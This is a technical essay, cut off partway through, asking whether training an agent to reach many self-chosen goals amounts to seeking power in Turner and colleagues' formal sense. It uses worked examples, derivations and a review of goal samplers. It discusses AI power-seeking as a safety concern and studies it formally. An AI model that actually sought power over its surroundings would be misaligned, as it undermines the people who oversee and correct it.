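# Agents that set their own goals and the formal measure of power: does learning to reach many goals amount to seeking power?

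## What are agents that set their own goals, and what does formal power measure?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to act in ways that bring it numerical reward. Usually an engineer decides what earns reward, and the agent learns that one task. An autotelic agent instead generates its own goals, rewards itself for reaching them, and learns a single policy that can reach many of them. The idea comes largely from developmental robotics, which builds learning machines modeled on how children learn. *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Colas, Karch and colleagues, 2020) proposed the name, from the Greek *auto* (self) and *telos* (end or goal).

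Some AI safety researchers expect highly intelligent agents to seek power over their surroundings almost whatever their goals are, because power helps with nearly any goal. Others think this view projects human instincts onto machines. To help clarify the dispute, *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) defines a mathematical measure called POWER, capitalised to distinguish it from the everyday word. It is roughly the value that a perfectly competent agent could obtain from a given state, averaged over many possible goals.

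An autotelic agent trains to do well across many goals, and POWER measures how well an agent could do across many goals. If these are equivalent, ordinary skill-learning is practice in gaining power, and anyone who builds an autotelic agent should expect it to protect its options. Otherwise, the two may be similar only in notation. To find out, we need to compare the definitions fairly closely.

### States, rewards and values

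In a simple example, a robot moves around a flat with three rooms in a row: west, middle and east. The state is the room the robot is in, and its actions are to step west, step east or stay put. A policy is a rule that picks an action in every state. The reward is a number for each state, received at every time step the robot spends there. Here it is 1 for the east room and 0 for the other two. The discount rate, γ, is a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks later rewards, so a reward t steps away is multiplied by γ^t. The closer γ is to 1, the more patient the agent is.

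The value of a state under a policy is the discounted total reward the agent can expect if it starts there and follows the policy. With γ = 0.9, a robot that starts in the east room and stays there collects 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 and so on, which adds up to 10. If it starts in the middle room, the rewards begin one step later and total 9. From the west room, they begin two steps later and total 8.1. These are the optimal values, written V∗, because no policy does better. A robot that stays put everywhere would get 0 from the west room, so the value depends on the policy as well as the state.

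A Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model in this field, consists of states, actions, the rules by which actions change states, and a reward. Autotelic training and POWER both keep the first three fixed and vary the reward.

### One policy for many goals

Suppose the robot should be in the west room on some days and in the middle room on others. The rooms and doors are the same as before, and only the reward changes. Colas and colleagues define a goal as a compact description of what to achieve, paired with a reward function that measures progress towards it. The description can be a set of coordinates for a block on a table, a picture of the desired scene, or a sentence about what should go in which drawer. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a general overview of the field, describes the simplest reward, which is 1 when the state is the goal and 0 otherwise. It also describes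 a graded reward that grows with the similarity between, say, a camera image and a sentence. *Autotelic Reinforcement Learning in Multi-Agent Environments* (Nisioti, Masquil and colleagues, 2022) uses a household robot to show why the reward has to depend on the goal. Turning on the oven should bring a reward if the task is to prepare food, and a penalty if the task is to make sure the tenant can safely leave for the weekend.

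A goal-conditioned policy takes the current state and a goal as inputs and returns an action. From the middle room, such a policy steps east for one goal and west for another. *SHIRO* (2022), a paper on hierarchical reinforcement learning, writes out what training aims at. At the start of every episode (one run of the agent through its environment) the procedure draws a goal g from a distribution P(g), and the best policy π is the one that maximises

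J(π) = E[ Σ γ^t · R(s_t, a_t, g) ]

where s_t and a_t are the state and action at step t, and E averages over the goals and over whatever happens along the way. Goals enter this formula as an average, each with a weight equal to how often it comes up.

Value functions can depend on goals too. Colas and colleagues trace the idea of one agent with many goals back to 1993. Horde, a 2011 architecture, kept a separate value function for each goal and updated them all from the same experience. *Universal Value Function Approximators* (Schaul, Horgan and colleagues, 2015) replaced the collection with one function, V(s, g), that estimates the optimal value of any state s for any goal g. "Universal" means that the function can generalise to any goal in a stated set, including goals absent from its training.

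Schaul and colleagues' method starts from a table of values, with a row for each state and a column for each goal. For the three-room robot, at γ = 0.9 and with a reward of 1 for every step in the goal room, the full table is small:

| Robot stands in | Goal: west | Goal: middle | Goal: east |
|---|---|---|---|
| West | 10 | 9 | 8.1 |
| Middle | 9 | 10 | 9 |
| East | 8.1 | 9 | 10 |

In a larger world most cells are blank, because the agent has tried only a few combinations of state and goal. But neighbouring states tend to have similar rows and neighbouring goals similar columns, so a short list of numbers for each state and another for each goal can be enough to reproduce the known cells and fill in the rest. Schaul and colleagues find these lists by factorising the table, then train one neural network to produce the lists for states and another to produce those for goals. In a small grid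 world with patches of deadly lava, they trained the function on a random half of the goals, and it gave useful values for the other half. In a maze of four rooms, they trained it only on goals in three rooms, and the agent could also steer to goals in the fourth. The agent had already encountered states in the fourth room, so the experiment tested generalisation to new goals but not to new states.

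When Schaul and colleagues allowed longer lists in these experiments, the agent's choices reached the optimal level early, while its estimates of value kept improving. An agent can evidently be good at reaching goals even while its network's estimates of what each state is worth are still somewhat wrong.

With 1-or-0 rewards, an agent that has never reached its goal has never received a reward, so it has nothing to learn from. Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Hindsight Experience Replay*, got round this by letting the agent reuse a failed attempt as a success at some other goal. They give the example of a shot that misses the net but would have scored if the net had been further to the right. *GCHR* (2025), a later method that builds on the technique, describes the procedure. For each step of an attempt, the method picks a situation that the agent reached at that step or later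 in the same attempt, perhaps the final one or a random one, and stores the step again with that situation as the new goal. If a robot sets out for the east room and gets stuck in the middle, its attempt can be reused as a demonstration of how to reach the middle.

*Preliminary Tests of the Anticipatory Classifier System with Hindsight Experience Replay* (2026) describes the effect as turning a sparse reward into a dense one, so that the agent learns how its environment works whether or not it accomplished the original task. The technique works with any off-policy algorithm, meaning one that can learn from behaviour its current policy would not have produced. Because part of the training batch now concerns goals that the agent happened to reach, the average that training improves is no longer exactly the average over P(g).

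### The autotelic training loop

None of this makes an agent autotelic. Schaul and colleagues explicitly did not address where goals come from, and in standard multi-goal training the engineer supplies both the goals and their rewards. Colas and colleagues list four things that a fully autotelic agent must learn besides its policy: how to represent goals, which goals belong to the goal space, how often to pursue each, and how to measure its own progress. The goal sampler is the part of the agent that chooses the next goal.

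Colas and colleagues count an architecture as autotelic if the agent selects its own goals, even if engineers have fixed the representation, the range of goals and the rewards. Whether a system qualifies depends partly on where one draws the boundary of the agent. Their example is Agent57, which picks a parameter at the start of each training episode to balance two kinds of reward. Its designers did not speak of goals, but Agent57 is autotelic if the mechanism that picks the parameter counts as part of the agent. The agents that Nisioti and colleagues study sample goals at random from a fixed list. An agent that "sets its own goals" therefore need not deliberate, and may do no more than contain the random number generator that picks them.

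Researchers have recently extended the term to language models. *LLM Agents Beyond Utility* (2025) describes an agent that generates its own tasks within the standing instructions in its prompt. *Is this machine playing?* (2026) examines whether an agent named Eko starts to experiment and play without any request for tasks. The classic autotelic agent is more mechanical. In the survey by Colas and colleagues, it begins with an empty memory, an untrained policy, a reward function, a space of goals and a goal sampler, and then repeats the following loop.

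1. Reset: the environment goes back to a starting state, which the agent observes.
2. Sample a goal: the goal sampler picks one, and may take the starting state into account.
3. Act: the agent follows its goal-conditioned policy, with the chosen goal as input, for the length of the episode.
4. Store: each transition, consisting of a state, an action and the next state, goes into memory.
5. Relabel: the agent draws a batch of transitions from memory, attaches hindsight goals to them, and computes with its own reward function what each transition earns under its new goal.
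6. Update the policy: a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the goal-conditioned policy so that it earns more of this reward.
7. Update the sampler: the agent revises which goals it will favour, and may also revise its representation of goals and its reward function.

The environment resets before each new goal, so the agent begins from a starting state regardless of what it did to its surroundings in the previous episode. For example, a robot that locked itself in a cupboard in one episode starts the next one outside it. Systems differ considerably in how their samplers weight goals.

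The loop produces a repertoire of skills. Colas and colleagues concede that this repertoire is awkward to evaluate, because the designer of an open-ended agent cannot list in advance everything the agent might learn. They suggest several proxies, including the agent's success on goals that the experimenter chose and withheld from training. Such a test estimates competence, which is the average success, or average value, that the agent actually achieves over a stated set of goals from stated starting states.

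### From average value to POWER

Turner and colleagues start from a prominent philosophical view that power is the ability to achieve a range of goals. This view explains why money, which is useful for many projects, gives people power, and why someone under physical restraint, who can pursue hardly any goals, has little. As linguistic evidence, Turner noted on AXRP, a podcast that interviews AI safety researchers, that the French *pouvoir* is both the verb "to be able to" and the noun "power".

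In a Markov decision process, the optimal value of a state already measures how well an agent can achieve one goal from there. Turner and colleagues take the average of this over goals. Let D be a goal distribution, which assigns probabilities to reward functions R. These need not be goals of the "be in this room" kind; any way of giving numbers to states will do, as long as the numbers stay within bounds. The average optimal value of a state s is then

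E[ V∗(s, R) ], with R drawn from D.

To compute average optimal value, one first finds the best policy for each goal separately, then averages the values of those policies. The measure therefore describes an agent that knows its goal and acts optimally for it. In the three-room table, with all three goals equally likely, the average optimal value is the mean of a row, which is about 9.33 for the middle room and 9.03 for either end. A robot that had to settle on one course of action before learning its goal would do far worse. Whatever it did, it would be in the right room a third of the time on average and would collect 3.33.

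*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), a philosophical paper on the case for expecting power-seeking, presents this quantity as a first pass at the definition, with the distribution standing for uncertainty about which reward function applies. Turner and colleagues found two faults in it. It credits the agent with the reward of the state it is already in, over which the agent has no control. A room that happened to pay well would look powerful even if it had no doors. The total also tends to grow without limit as γ approaches 1, simply because a patient agent adds up more terms. POWER repairs both:

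POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ · E[ V∗(s, R) − R(s) ]

Subtracting R(s) removes the present reward and leaves the rewards from the next step onwards, weighted by γ, γ², γ³ and so on. These weights sum to γ/(1 − γ). The factor in front is the inverse of that sum, so multiplying by it makes the weights add up to 1. POWER is therefore a weighted average of the reward per step that a perfect player would get in the future, on the same scale as the rewards.

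For the three-room robot, the middle room has a POWER of exactly 1 and the end rooms about 0.967. Turner and colleagues prove that no state's POWER can exceed the expected reward of the best state. A state attains this maximum if the agent can reach every state from it in one step and can stay in any of them, as it can from the middle room. They also prove that when two states can each reach the other in one step, their POWER differs by at most (1 − γ) times the range of the rewards, a bound of 0.1 here. For a patient agent, then, POWER is nearly the same in all the places it can move among freely, and large differences have to come from moves it cannot easily reverse.

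Averaging over goals is one of several ways to formalise power. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) compares sets of options directly. In its simplest version, one position gives more power than another if it offers every probability distribution over outcomes that the other offers, and more. This needs no goal distribution, but it leaves many pairs of positions unranked. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) does aggregate over goals, to measure the power of a human whom an AI system is meant to help. Whereas POWER assumes optimal play, this measure starts from the chance that the person would reach each goal given how everyone is likely to behave. Turner and colleagues' variant, suboptimal POWER, similarly uses the policies an agent really has.

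### The fork

Turner and colleagues illustrate their definition with a small, fork-shaped environment. The agent starts at a junction with three paths. One leads to a terminal state, which the agent can never leave. The left path leads to a branch with a lower and an upper state. The agent can stay in the lower state indefinitely, but must return to it immediately after entering the upper one. The right path leads to a similar branch, except that the agent can stay in either state. Each state's reward is drawn independently and uniformly at random between 0 and 1.

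A single draw averages 1/2 and the larger of two draws averages 2/3, which is enough to work out the POWER of each state. In the terminal state, the agent gets the same single draw forever, so the POWER is 1/2. From the lower right state, it can go to whichever of the two states has the higher reward and stay there, so the POWER is 2/3.

From the lower left state, the agent can choose the better of the two states on the next step, which is worth 2/3 on average. If that is the upper state, the agent must come back down on the step after; otherwise it stays in the lower state. Either way, it is in the lower state on every second step, and that state is worth 1/2 on average. Steps worth 2/3 and 1/2 therefore alternate, and with later steps discounted, the weighted average is (2/3 + γ/2)/(1 + γ).

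| State | What the agent can do from the next step on | POWER | POWER at γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal | Nothing but remain | 1/2 | 0.50 |
| Lower left | Remain, or visit the upper state every other step | (2/3 + γ/2)/(1 + γ) | 0.59 |
| Lower right | Remain, or move to the upper state and remain there | 2/3 | 0.67 |

The order is the same for every γ strictly between 0 and 1, but the size of the gap between left and right depends on how patient the agent is. For a very short-sighted agent, the lower left state is nearly as good as the lower right, because both offer two choices for the next step and later steps hardly count. As γ approaches 1, the figure for the lower left falls towards 7/12, or about 0.58.

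These numbers are for the uniform distribution. Turner and colleagues point out that a distribution with all its weight on the goal of being in the terminal state gives that state the highest POWER. A state's POWER is defined only relative to a goal distribution and a discount rate, so their theorems concern orderings that hold for most ways of reassigning rewards to states.

One action seeks more POWER than another if the state it leads to has at least as much POWER, on average when the outcome depends on chance. At the junction, going right seeks more POWER than stepping into the terminal state, because the first state on the right-hand way has a POWER of 2/3, by the same arithmetic as before, and the terminal state has 1/2. The definition compares actions only by where they lead, so the agent's reasons for acting play no role. An agent whose only goal is to stand in the upper right state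 also turns right at the junction, and this counts as POWER-seeking even though the agent has never represented any other goal.

### Two averages over goals

Autotelic training and POWER both involve an average over goals. Training improves the average value that one goal-conditioned policy earns from the starting states, over the goals that the sampler draws. POWER is the average value that the best policy for each goal could earn from any given state, over the goals in D, after subtracting the present reward and rescaling. A universal value function appears to connect the two, because averaging its values for one state across goals estimates that state's average optimal value. Turner and colleagues cite the regularities that Schaul and colleagues found across goals as a sign that some states are valuable for many reward functions, and so powerful.

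The claim that an agent which learns to reach many goals is learning to seek POWER conflates three properties. The agent might be able to reach many goals from its current state. It might estimate how valuable each state is for many goals. And it might choose actions because they lead to states that are valuable for many goals. The training loop clearly works on the first property. It is still an open question whether the average that training improves is the same quantity as the average in POWER, and whether getting better at reaching many goals leads the agent to choose actions for the third reason.

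## Does training on sampled goals maximise average optimal value?

In the ideal case, where the goal distribution stays fixed and the policy can behave differently for every goal, the best score training can reach equals the average optimal value of the starting states. Training reaches that score by improving the policy, which doesn't change the POWER of any state. Real agents fall short of this ideal, and their estimates of average value can be wrong in ways that matter particularly for POWER.

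### The objective and its maximum

*PlanGAN* (2020), a method for learning to reach goals when rewards are rare, writes the training objective with the average over starting states made explicit. In terms of values, the objective is

J(π) = E[ V^π(s₀, g) ]

where s₀ is the starting state and V^π(s₀, g) is its value under the policy π for goal g. Finding the maximum of J takes three steps.

1. Fix one starting state and one goal. By the definition of optimal value, no policy can earn more than V∗(s₀, g).
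2. Average over starting states and goals. Since the limit in step 1 holds for every pair, J(π) cannot exceed E[ V∗(s₀, g) ].
3. Build a policy that reaches this limit. Every goal has at least one policy that is optimal from all states at once. Let the goal-conditioned policy copy that one whenever it receives g as input. It then earns V∗(s₀, g) for every pair.

The maximum of J is therefore E[ V∗(s₀, g) ]. This is Turner and colleagues' average optimal value, with P(g) as the goal distribution and a further average over starting states. The third step depends on the goal being an input to the policy. The robot's behaviour when its goal is the east room does not restrict its behaviour when its goal is the west room, so a single policy can be optimal for every goal.

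POWER follows by subtracting the reward of the starting state and rescaling:

E[ POWER(s₀) ] = (1 − γ)/γ · ( max J − E[ R(s₀) ] )

The subtracted term does not depend on the policy and the factor in front is a positive constant, so a policy that maximises J also maximises the rescaled version. For example, when the three-room robot starts in the middle room with γ = 0.9 and all three goals are equally likely, the maximum of J is 9.33 and the expected reward of the starting room is 0.33. The difference is 9, and multiplying it by the factor, 1/9, gives 1, which is the POWER of the middle room. *PlanGAN* rewards the agent for the state it moves into instead of the state it is in. Under that convention, the starting reward is not in the sum, and average POWER is (1 − γ) times the maximum of J.

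Some ordinary training choices break the equality. *Inverting the Bellman Equation* (2026), which studies what value functions reveal about an agent's knowledge of its environment, trains a simulated arm in episodes that end as soon as the arm reaches its goal. This would do no harm in the three-room flat, where the robot can stay in any room, because ending on arrival divides every value by ten and preserves their order. It does matter in the fork-shaped environment, where the agent can visit the upper left state only every other step from the lower left state, but can go up from the lower right state and stay. With continuing rewards and γ = 0.9, those two goals are worth 4.7 and 9. If the episode ends on arrival, both are worth 0.9, so the average no longer reflects the advantage of the right-hand branch.

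Fixed episode lengths can have a similar effect. At γ = 0.99, about 60% of the total discounted weight lies beyond the fiftieth step, so an objective that counts only 50 steps of reward has a much shorter horizon than POWER at the same discount rate. The derivation also assumes a fixed P(g), so a goal sampler that changes its probabilities during training changes the target too.

### What training can change

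The derivation maximises over policies. POWER depends on the state, the goal distribution, the discount rate and the rules by which actions change states, but not on the agent's policy. Training the policy therefore cannot raise the POWER of the middle room.

What training reduces is regret, the difference between the value an agent could have obtained and the value it obtains:

J(π) = E[ V∗(s₀, g) ] − E[ V∗(s₀, g) − V^π(s₀, g) ]

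The first term is constant and the second is the average regret. A robot that starts in the middle room and never moves collects 10 when the goal is the middle room and 0 otherwise. Its J is 3.33 and its average regret is 6. Training can raise J to 9.33 and reduce the regret to zero, but the POWER of the middle room stays at 1.

J also leaves out much of the environment. It gives weight only to the starting states and the states the policy passes through on the way to its goals. A robot that always starts in the middle and plays perfectly enters the west room only when west is the goal, and then it stays there. It could therefore have the highest possible J and still be very bad at getting from the west room to the east room, although the west room has a POWER of 0.967. In practice, exploration and mistakes take an agent into situations like this and it learns something about them, but it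 could maximise J without that learning.

### Two ways for a limited agent to gain power

Training does raise one version of POWER. Turner and colleagues point out that some policy has the reader of their paper choosing a winning lottery ticket, yet it would be odd to say that the reader has the power to win the lottery. Optimal play can depend on knowledge that no real agent has. They therefore introduce a function, pol, that takes a reward function and a discount rate and returns, informally, the best policy the agent knows about. Suboptimal POWER replaces the optimal policies with these. For γ strictly between 0 and 1, their definition is equivalent to

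POWER^pol(s) = (1 − γ)/γ · E[ V^pol(s, R) − R(s) ]

A goal-conditioned policy can serve as pol, because it also takes in a goal and returns a way of behaving. The average suboptimal POWER of the starting states is then J, after the same subtraction and rescaling as before. So training on sampled goals does increase a form of POWER, the suboptimal POWER of the starting states, which can't exceed their POWER.

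Turner and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that has 10^(10^10) actions. At the start, half of them lead left and half lead right. On the left, half the actions lead to one terminal state and half to another. On the right, one action leads to a third terminal state, one to a fourth, and all the rest to a fifth. An agent that tries actions at random will soon find three of the five terminal states, but it has practically no chance of finding the two that can each be reached by only one action.

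The example takes the limit of a perfectly patient agent, where only the final state's reward matters. Rewards are assumed to be independent and uniform, as in the fork. The largest of n rewards then averages n/(n + 1), and this formula gives suboptimal POWER at three stages of learning.

At first the agent knows nothing about its environment and acts at random whatever the goal, so it gets an average draw, worth 1/2. Later it knows how to reach three terminal states and picks the best of them for each goal, which is worth 3/4. Finally it knows everything, picks the best of five, and gets 5/6. The POWER of the start is 5/6 at all three stages. The same arithmetic gives figures for the states on the left and the right:

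| What the agent knows | At the start | On the left | On the right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing; acts at random | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| How to reach three terminal states | 3/4 | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| Everything (suboptimal POWER equals POWER) | 5/6 | 2/3 | 3/4 |

According to Turner and colleagues, a bounded agent gains power both by improving its policies and by moving to states where its policies achieve more. In the table, improving its policies takes the agent down a column, while moving within the environment takes it into the left or right column. Which move is better depends on what the agent knows. With partial knowledge, it has more suboptimal POWER on the left, where it can choose between two outcomes, than on the right, where it knows of only one. But the right has more POWER, so an agent that went by POWER instead of its actual abilities would go right.

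Ordinary goal-conditioned training rewards only the improvement of policies. Within an episode, reward depends only on the sampled goal. If the goal is to be in the fifth terminal state, the agent receives a reward for going right and none for going left, however many other goals it could have reached on the left. The average over goals appears only when we combine the results of many episodes. The agent never receives a reward for being in a state that is valuable on average. The best action for a particular goal may lead to such a state, but training reinforces the action because it helps reach that goal.

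### Training for every reward function

An autotelic agent's goals are often single states or small regions, whereas Turner and colleagues allow any bounded assignment of rewards to states. Work on zero-shot reinforcement learning narrows this difference. A zero-shot agent learns about its environment before it is told its task. It then receives a reward function and must act suitably at once, with no further training or planning. *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (Di Ventura, Kleuker and colleagues, 2025) writes the zero-shot objective in the same form as J, with a distribution over reward functions in place of P(g). It treats goal-conditioned learning as the case in which each task is to reach one state. Other systems it describes can handle a wider range of tasks. One of them, Functional Reward Encoding, represents a task by a sample of states and their rewards,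 and trains on a mixture of goal-reaching rewards, linear rewards and rewards from random neural networks.

Designers usually do not know which tasks the agent will face, so most zero-shot methods train on some substitute for expected performance. Ollivier (2025), in *Tackling the Zero-Shot RL Loss Directly*, proves that a substitute is often unnecessary. The designer can choose a prior, meaning an assumed distribution over reward functions, and optimise the expected return under it directly. The proof covers several quite uninformative priors:

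- White noise gives every state an independent Gaussian reward.
- A Dirichlet prior favours smooth rewards, so that states which follow one another tend to have similar rewards.
- A goal-reaching prior puts all the reward on one randomly chosen state.
- A scattered prior puts rewards on several random states, with random weights that may be negative.

With suitable scaling, the scattered prior approaches white noise as its number of states grows. So the narrow goals of a typical autotelic agent and the independent rewards in the fork are near opposite ends of the same family of priors. The match with POWER is not exact, because Gaussian rewards have no upper limit and Turner and colleagues require one. Ollivier also shows that an agent can train on a mixture of priors by switching between them from step to step, because the expected return under a mixture is the weighted average of the separate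 expected returns.

The proposed algorithm for the Gaussian priors compresses each reward function into a short list of numbers, z, by comparing it with a set of learned features of states. It then repeatedly picks a random z, trains a policy for the reward that z describes, estimates how much time the policy spends in each state, and adjusts the features to give the states the policy visits a higher score for that z. An earlier method, VISR, does almost the same thing, but it was designed to make z recognisable from the states the agent visits.

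Ollivier remarks that without computational limits the problem is easy in theory, because an agent could compute the optimal policy for every reward function in advance. This gives the policy from the third step of the derivation. A practical agent has only a limited z, so different reward functions end up with the same z and share a policy, which can at best be optimal for their average.

We can calculate the reduction in J for the three-room robot. Suppose that it starts in the middle room and that its policy receives only one bit about the goal, which distinguishes east from "west or middle". The robot gets the full 9 when the goal is east. For the other two goals it must follow a single policy, which earns 5 on average. Its J is then 6.33, halfway between the 3.33 of a robot that never learns its goal and the 9.33 of a robot that always does. The POWER of the middle room is the same for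 all three robots.

In larger environments, the loss can be much greater. Ollivier analyses an agent that can jump directly to any state and has a single feature to describe its task. Under any Gaussian prior, the best feature is nonzero at only two states, and the agent goes to whichever of them has the higher reward. If there are 100 states with independent standard normal rewards, the higher of two rewards is about 0.56 on average and the highest of all 100 is about 2.5, so this agent gets less than a quarter of the average reward available.

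With a pure goal-reaching prior, the same agent might lose nothing, because one number is enough to label 100 different goals. The loss from finite capacity therefore depends heavily on the goal distribution. An autotelic agent with simple goals can come close to average optimal value for those goals but remain far from it for the broad distributions that Turner and colleagues use in their examples.

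*Task Inference Beyond Least Squares in Behavioral Foundation Models* (2026) describes the same limit for zero-shot agents that represent rewards as weighted sums of learned features. If the features can reproduce a reward exactly, the agent retrieves an optimal policy for it. Many rewards can't be reproduced exactly, and performance on those suffers. Some evidence on the size of the loss in practice comes from experiments by Touati and colleagues, cited in *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025), on the DeepMind Control Suite, a collection of simulated bodies and movement tasks. Their zero-shot policies did about 80% as well on unseen tasks as agents trained to convergence on each task separately. This doesn't mean that average regret is 20%, because the comparison agents may not have been optimal and a set of benchmark tasks is not a sample from a broad distribution of rewards.

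### When a learned average misjudges POWER

One can estimate J by running the policy on many goals and adding up the rewards. Apart from sampling error, this estimate is a lower bound on the average optimal value. The average of a network's predicted values V(s, g) over goals, however, can exceed the average optimal value. It is a good estimate only if the network's errors are small or happen to cancel out, and several known errors all push it upwards.

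*An Informational Curse of Horizon in Goal-Conditioned Policy Learning* (2026) describes GCIVL, a widely used method that learns values from recorded transitions without looking at the actions behind them. To approximate the best available action, it gives extra weight to transitions that turned out better than predicted. In an environment with randomness, this makes the values too high, because a transition can turn out well by luck rather than through the agent's choice. Suppose a machine tosses a coin and sends the agent either to a state worth 10 or to a state worth 0, whatever the agent does. Ignoring discounting, being at the machine is worth 5. GCIVL has a setting that runs from 0.5, which is neutral, up to 1. At 0.9, its estimate for the machine would be 9, close to the 10 it would be worth if the agent could choose the outcome. The paper adds that the method performs well in practice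 and is useful for comparing subgoals. But the error matters for POWER, which is meant to distinguish outcomes the agent can choose from outcomes that happen by chance.

Another error affects states close to failure. Contrastive methods estimate how likely the agent is to reach a goal by learning which future states tend to follow from a given state and action. *Arrive and Survive* (2026) examines the case where a failure, such as a fall, ends the attempt, and the method uses only the states before the failure as goals. The method treats this shortened future as if it were complete. At γ = 0.9, the first five steps carry only 41% of the discounted weight of an endless attempt, so scaling them up to 100% multiplies the estimate by about 2.4. The factor grows as attempts get shorter. The overestimate is therefore largest at states from which the agent nearly always fails within a few steps,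 and these states have little POWER.

Goals that the agent cannot reach cause a third problem. In offline learning, where an agent learns from a fixed set of recordings, a method may pair a state from one recording with a goal from another. *Dual Advantage Fields* (2026) notes that GCIVL and similar methods can overestimate the value of such a pair when nothing in the data connects the state to the goal. It also describes a remedy, penalising high values for pairs that are probably unreachable. The penalty works only as well as the method can identify those pairs.

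*Latent Representation Alignment for Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives an example of this kind of error in a maze, where GCIVL with a standard network gave high values to positions that were near the goal in a straight line but behind a wall. To find the cause, the paper swapped networks between GCIVL and QRL, a method that normally uses a network designed to represent distances. QRL became unstable and failed with the standard network. The paper concludes that QRL's advantage had come from its architecture, not its learning objective. More training with the same objective would presumably not have corrected GCIVL's values for positions behind walls.

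Errors about unreachable goals are a particular problem when estimating POWER. POWER barely varies among states that the agent can move between freely. At γ = 0.99, two neighbouring rooms differ by at most 0.01, so the estimates would have to be very accurate to rank them correctly. POWER differs more across moves that are hard to reverse and cut the agent off from many goals. If the network assigns substantial values to those lost goals, it overestimates the POWER of the dead end and so understates the differences that should be easiest to detect.

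Learned values can be far from the true ones. *Inverting the Bellman Equation* compared the two on Reacher, a simulated arm that has to bring its fingertip to a target, and found a normalised mean squared error of 0.57. On the usual scale, always predicting the average value would score 1, so these estimates were poor. However, the paper also derived a model of how the arm moves from the same values, and that model's error was only 0.00012. Extracting the model and calculating the optimal values from it might therefore give a better estimate of the arm's POWER than averaging the network's own predictions.

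The evidence is more encouraging about the order of values, which is usually what an agent needs to get right in order to act well. *Action-Sufficient Goal Representations* (2026) measured how often the learned value rose from one step to the next along optimal trajectories, as it should on the way to a goal, in simulated tasks where a robot moves cubes. The value rose on a high proportion of steps.

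But a network can rank states correctly for every goal and still rank their averages incorrectly. Suppose state A is worth 10 for one goal and 2 for another, while state B is worth 8 and 6. B has the higher average, 7 against 6. If a network triples every value for the first goal and gets the second goal right, it still ranks the two states correctly for each goal. But its averages are 16 for A and 15 for B, so it wrongly ranks A above B on average value, the comparison that matters for POWER.

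The network has to extrapolate in states that the agent has hardly visited, and Schaul and colleagues' four-room maze did not test this. *Epistemically-guided forward-backward exploration* (2025) offers a way to find these poorly covered areas. It trains an ensemble of estimators of where policies lead, treats their disagreement as a measure of uncertainty, and collects more data where they disagree widely. Disagreement is a useful warning sign, but its absence is weaker evidence that the estimates are right, because estimators with the same architecture could all make the same mistake about a wall.

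Small environments allow a more direct check. Turner and colleagues provide code that computes POWER exactly in small deterministic worlds when rewards are independent and uniform. One could train a universal value function in the same world on the same reward distribution, average its predictions for each state, and check whether those averages rank the states in the same order as POWER. The most informative comparison would be between the states before and after an irreversible move.

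## Which goals do the agents choose, and how does the choice change the average?

We can compare the POWER of two states only if we use the same goal distribution for both. An autotelic agent's goal sampler usually changes its distribution in response to the agent's recent successes and failures, so the best possible training score equals average optimal value only under the current distribution.

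Suppose that between two updates the policy changes from π to π′ and the goal distribution from P to P′. The change in the training score then has two parts:

J′(π′) − J(π) = E_P[ V^π′ − V^π ] + ( E_P′[ V^π′ ] − E_P[ V^π′ ] )

The first part is what the agent gained on its old goals. The second part comes only from switching goals, and it can be positive even when the agent has learned nothing. For example, a robot that starts in the west room of three and never moves scores 3.33 when the three goals are equally likely and γ = 0.9. If the sampler instead draws the west room half the time, the robot's score rises to 5.

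### Practice goals and target goals

Pitis, Chan and colleagues (2020), in *Maximum Entropy Gain Exploration for Long Horizon Multi-goal Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish three goal distributions. The desired distribution covers the goals used to test the agent. The pursued distribution covers the goals the sampler gives the policy. The achieved distribution covers the goals the agent has reached, intentionally or not. Hindsight relabelling adds a fourth, the goals in the training batch. In their method, the batch mixes goals from several sources, including the desired distribution, the goals the agent was pursuing and the goals it reached later in the same attempt.

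An agent can therefore pursue one set of goals and get better at another. Florensa, Held and colleagues (2017) use this in *Automatic Goal Generation for Reinforcement Learning Agents*. Their objective, fixed in advance, is what they call coverage, the agent's probability of success averaged uniformly over all goals in the goal space. They train the agent on a different, constantly changing set of goals because this raises coverage faster than practising on the whole space.

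In a system like this, the sampler chooses goals that help the agent learn, while the average that matters is taken over the designer's distribution of goals. The derivation in the previous section applies to that distribution, provided the agent eventually learns to do well on all the goals in it. If nobody specifies a desired distribution, the sampler also has to determine the average.

### How the samplers work

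The simplest sampler gives every goal in a fixed space the same probability. It approximates a plain average over that space, including goals the agent has mastered and goals it can never reach. A goal that cannot be reached from any state adds nothing to any state's value, so such goals shrink all the averages by the same factor and do not change the ranking of states, but the agent wastes practice on them. Florensa and colleagues tested uniform sampling with a point that can move only within a thin strip of its goal space. The strip fills 20% of the space in two dimensions and a rapidly shrinking share as dimensions are added. With more dimensions, the agent learned to reach less and less of the strip, because nearly every goal sampled was impossible.

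Florensa and colleagues' own sampler, Goal GAN, looks for goals of intermediate difficulty. After each round of training, it measures how often the agent reached each goal it tried, and marks those it reached 10% to 90% of the time. One neural network learns to tell these goals from the rest, and another learns to generate new goals that the first classifies as intermediate. Two thirds of the next round's goals come from the generator, and the rest come from a store of earlier goals so that the agent doesn't forget how to reach them. In a maze with several branching paths, coverage rose from 1.4% in the first round to 98% after 100 rounds.

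The agent's success rate on the goals it generates is a poor measure of this progress. The sampler keeps moving to goals with middling success rates, so the agent's overall rate may stay about the same even while it improves quickly. The sampler may also choose goals that depend on chance. If a coin toss decides whether the agent reaches a goal, success stays at 50% however long the agent practises. Colas and colleagues point out in their survey that a measure of difficulty can't distinguish such a goal from one the agent has half learned.

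Measuring progress instead of difficulty largely avoids this problem. Colas, Fournier and colleagues (2018), in *CURIOUS*, train a simulated robot arm on several kinds of goal, which they call modules: reaching a point, pushing a cube, placing it somewhere in the air and stacking it on another cube. In about a tenth of its episodes, the arm tests itself on a random module without exploratory noise. Its learning progress, LP, on a module is its success rate over the most recent tests minus its success rate over the same number of tests before those. The sampler picks module i, out of N, with probability

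p(i) = ε/N + (1 − ε) · |LP(i)| / Σ |LP(j)|

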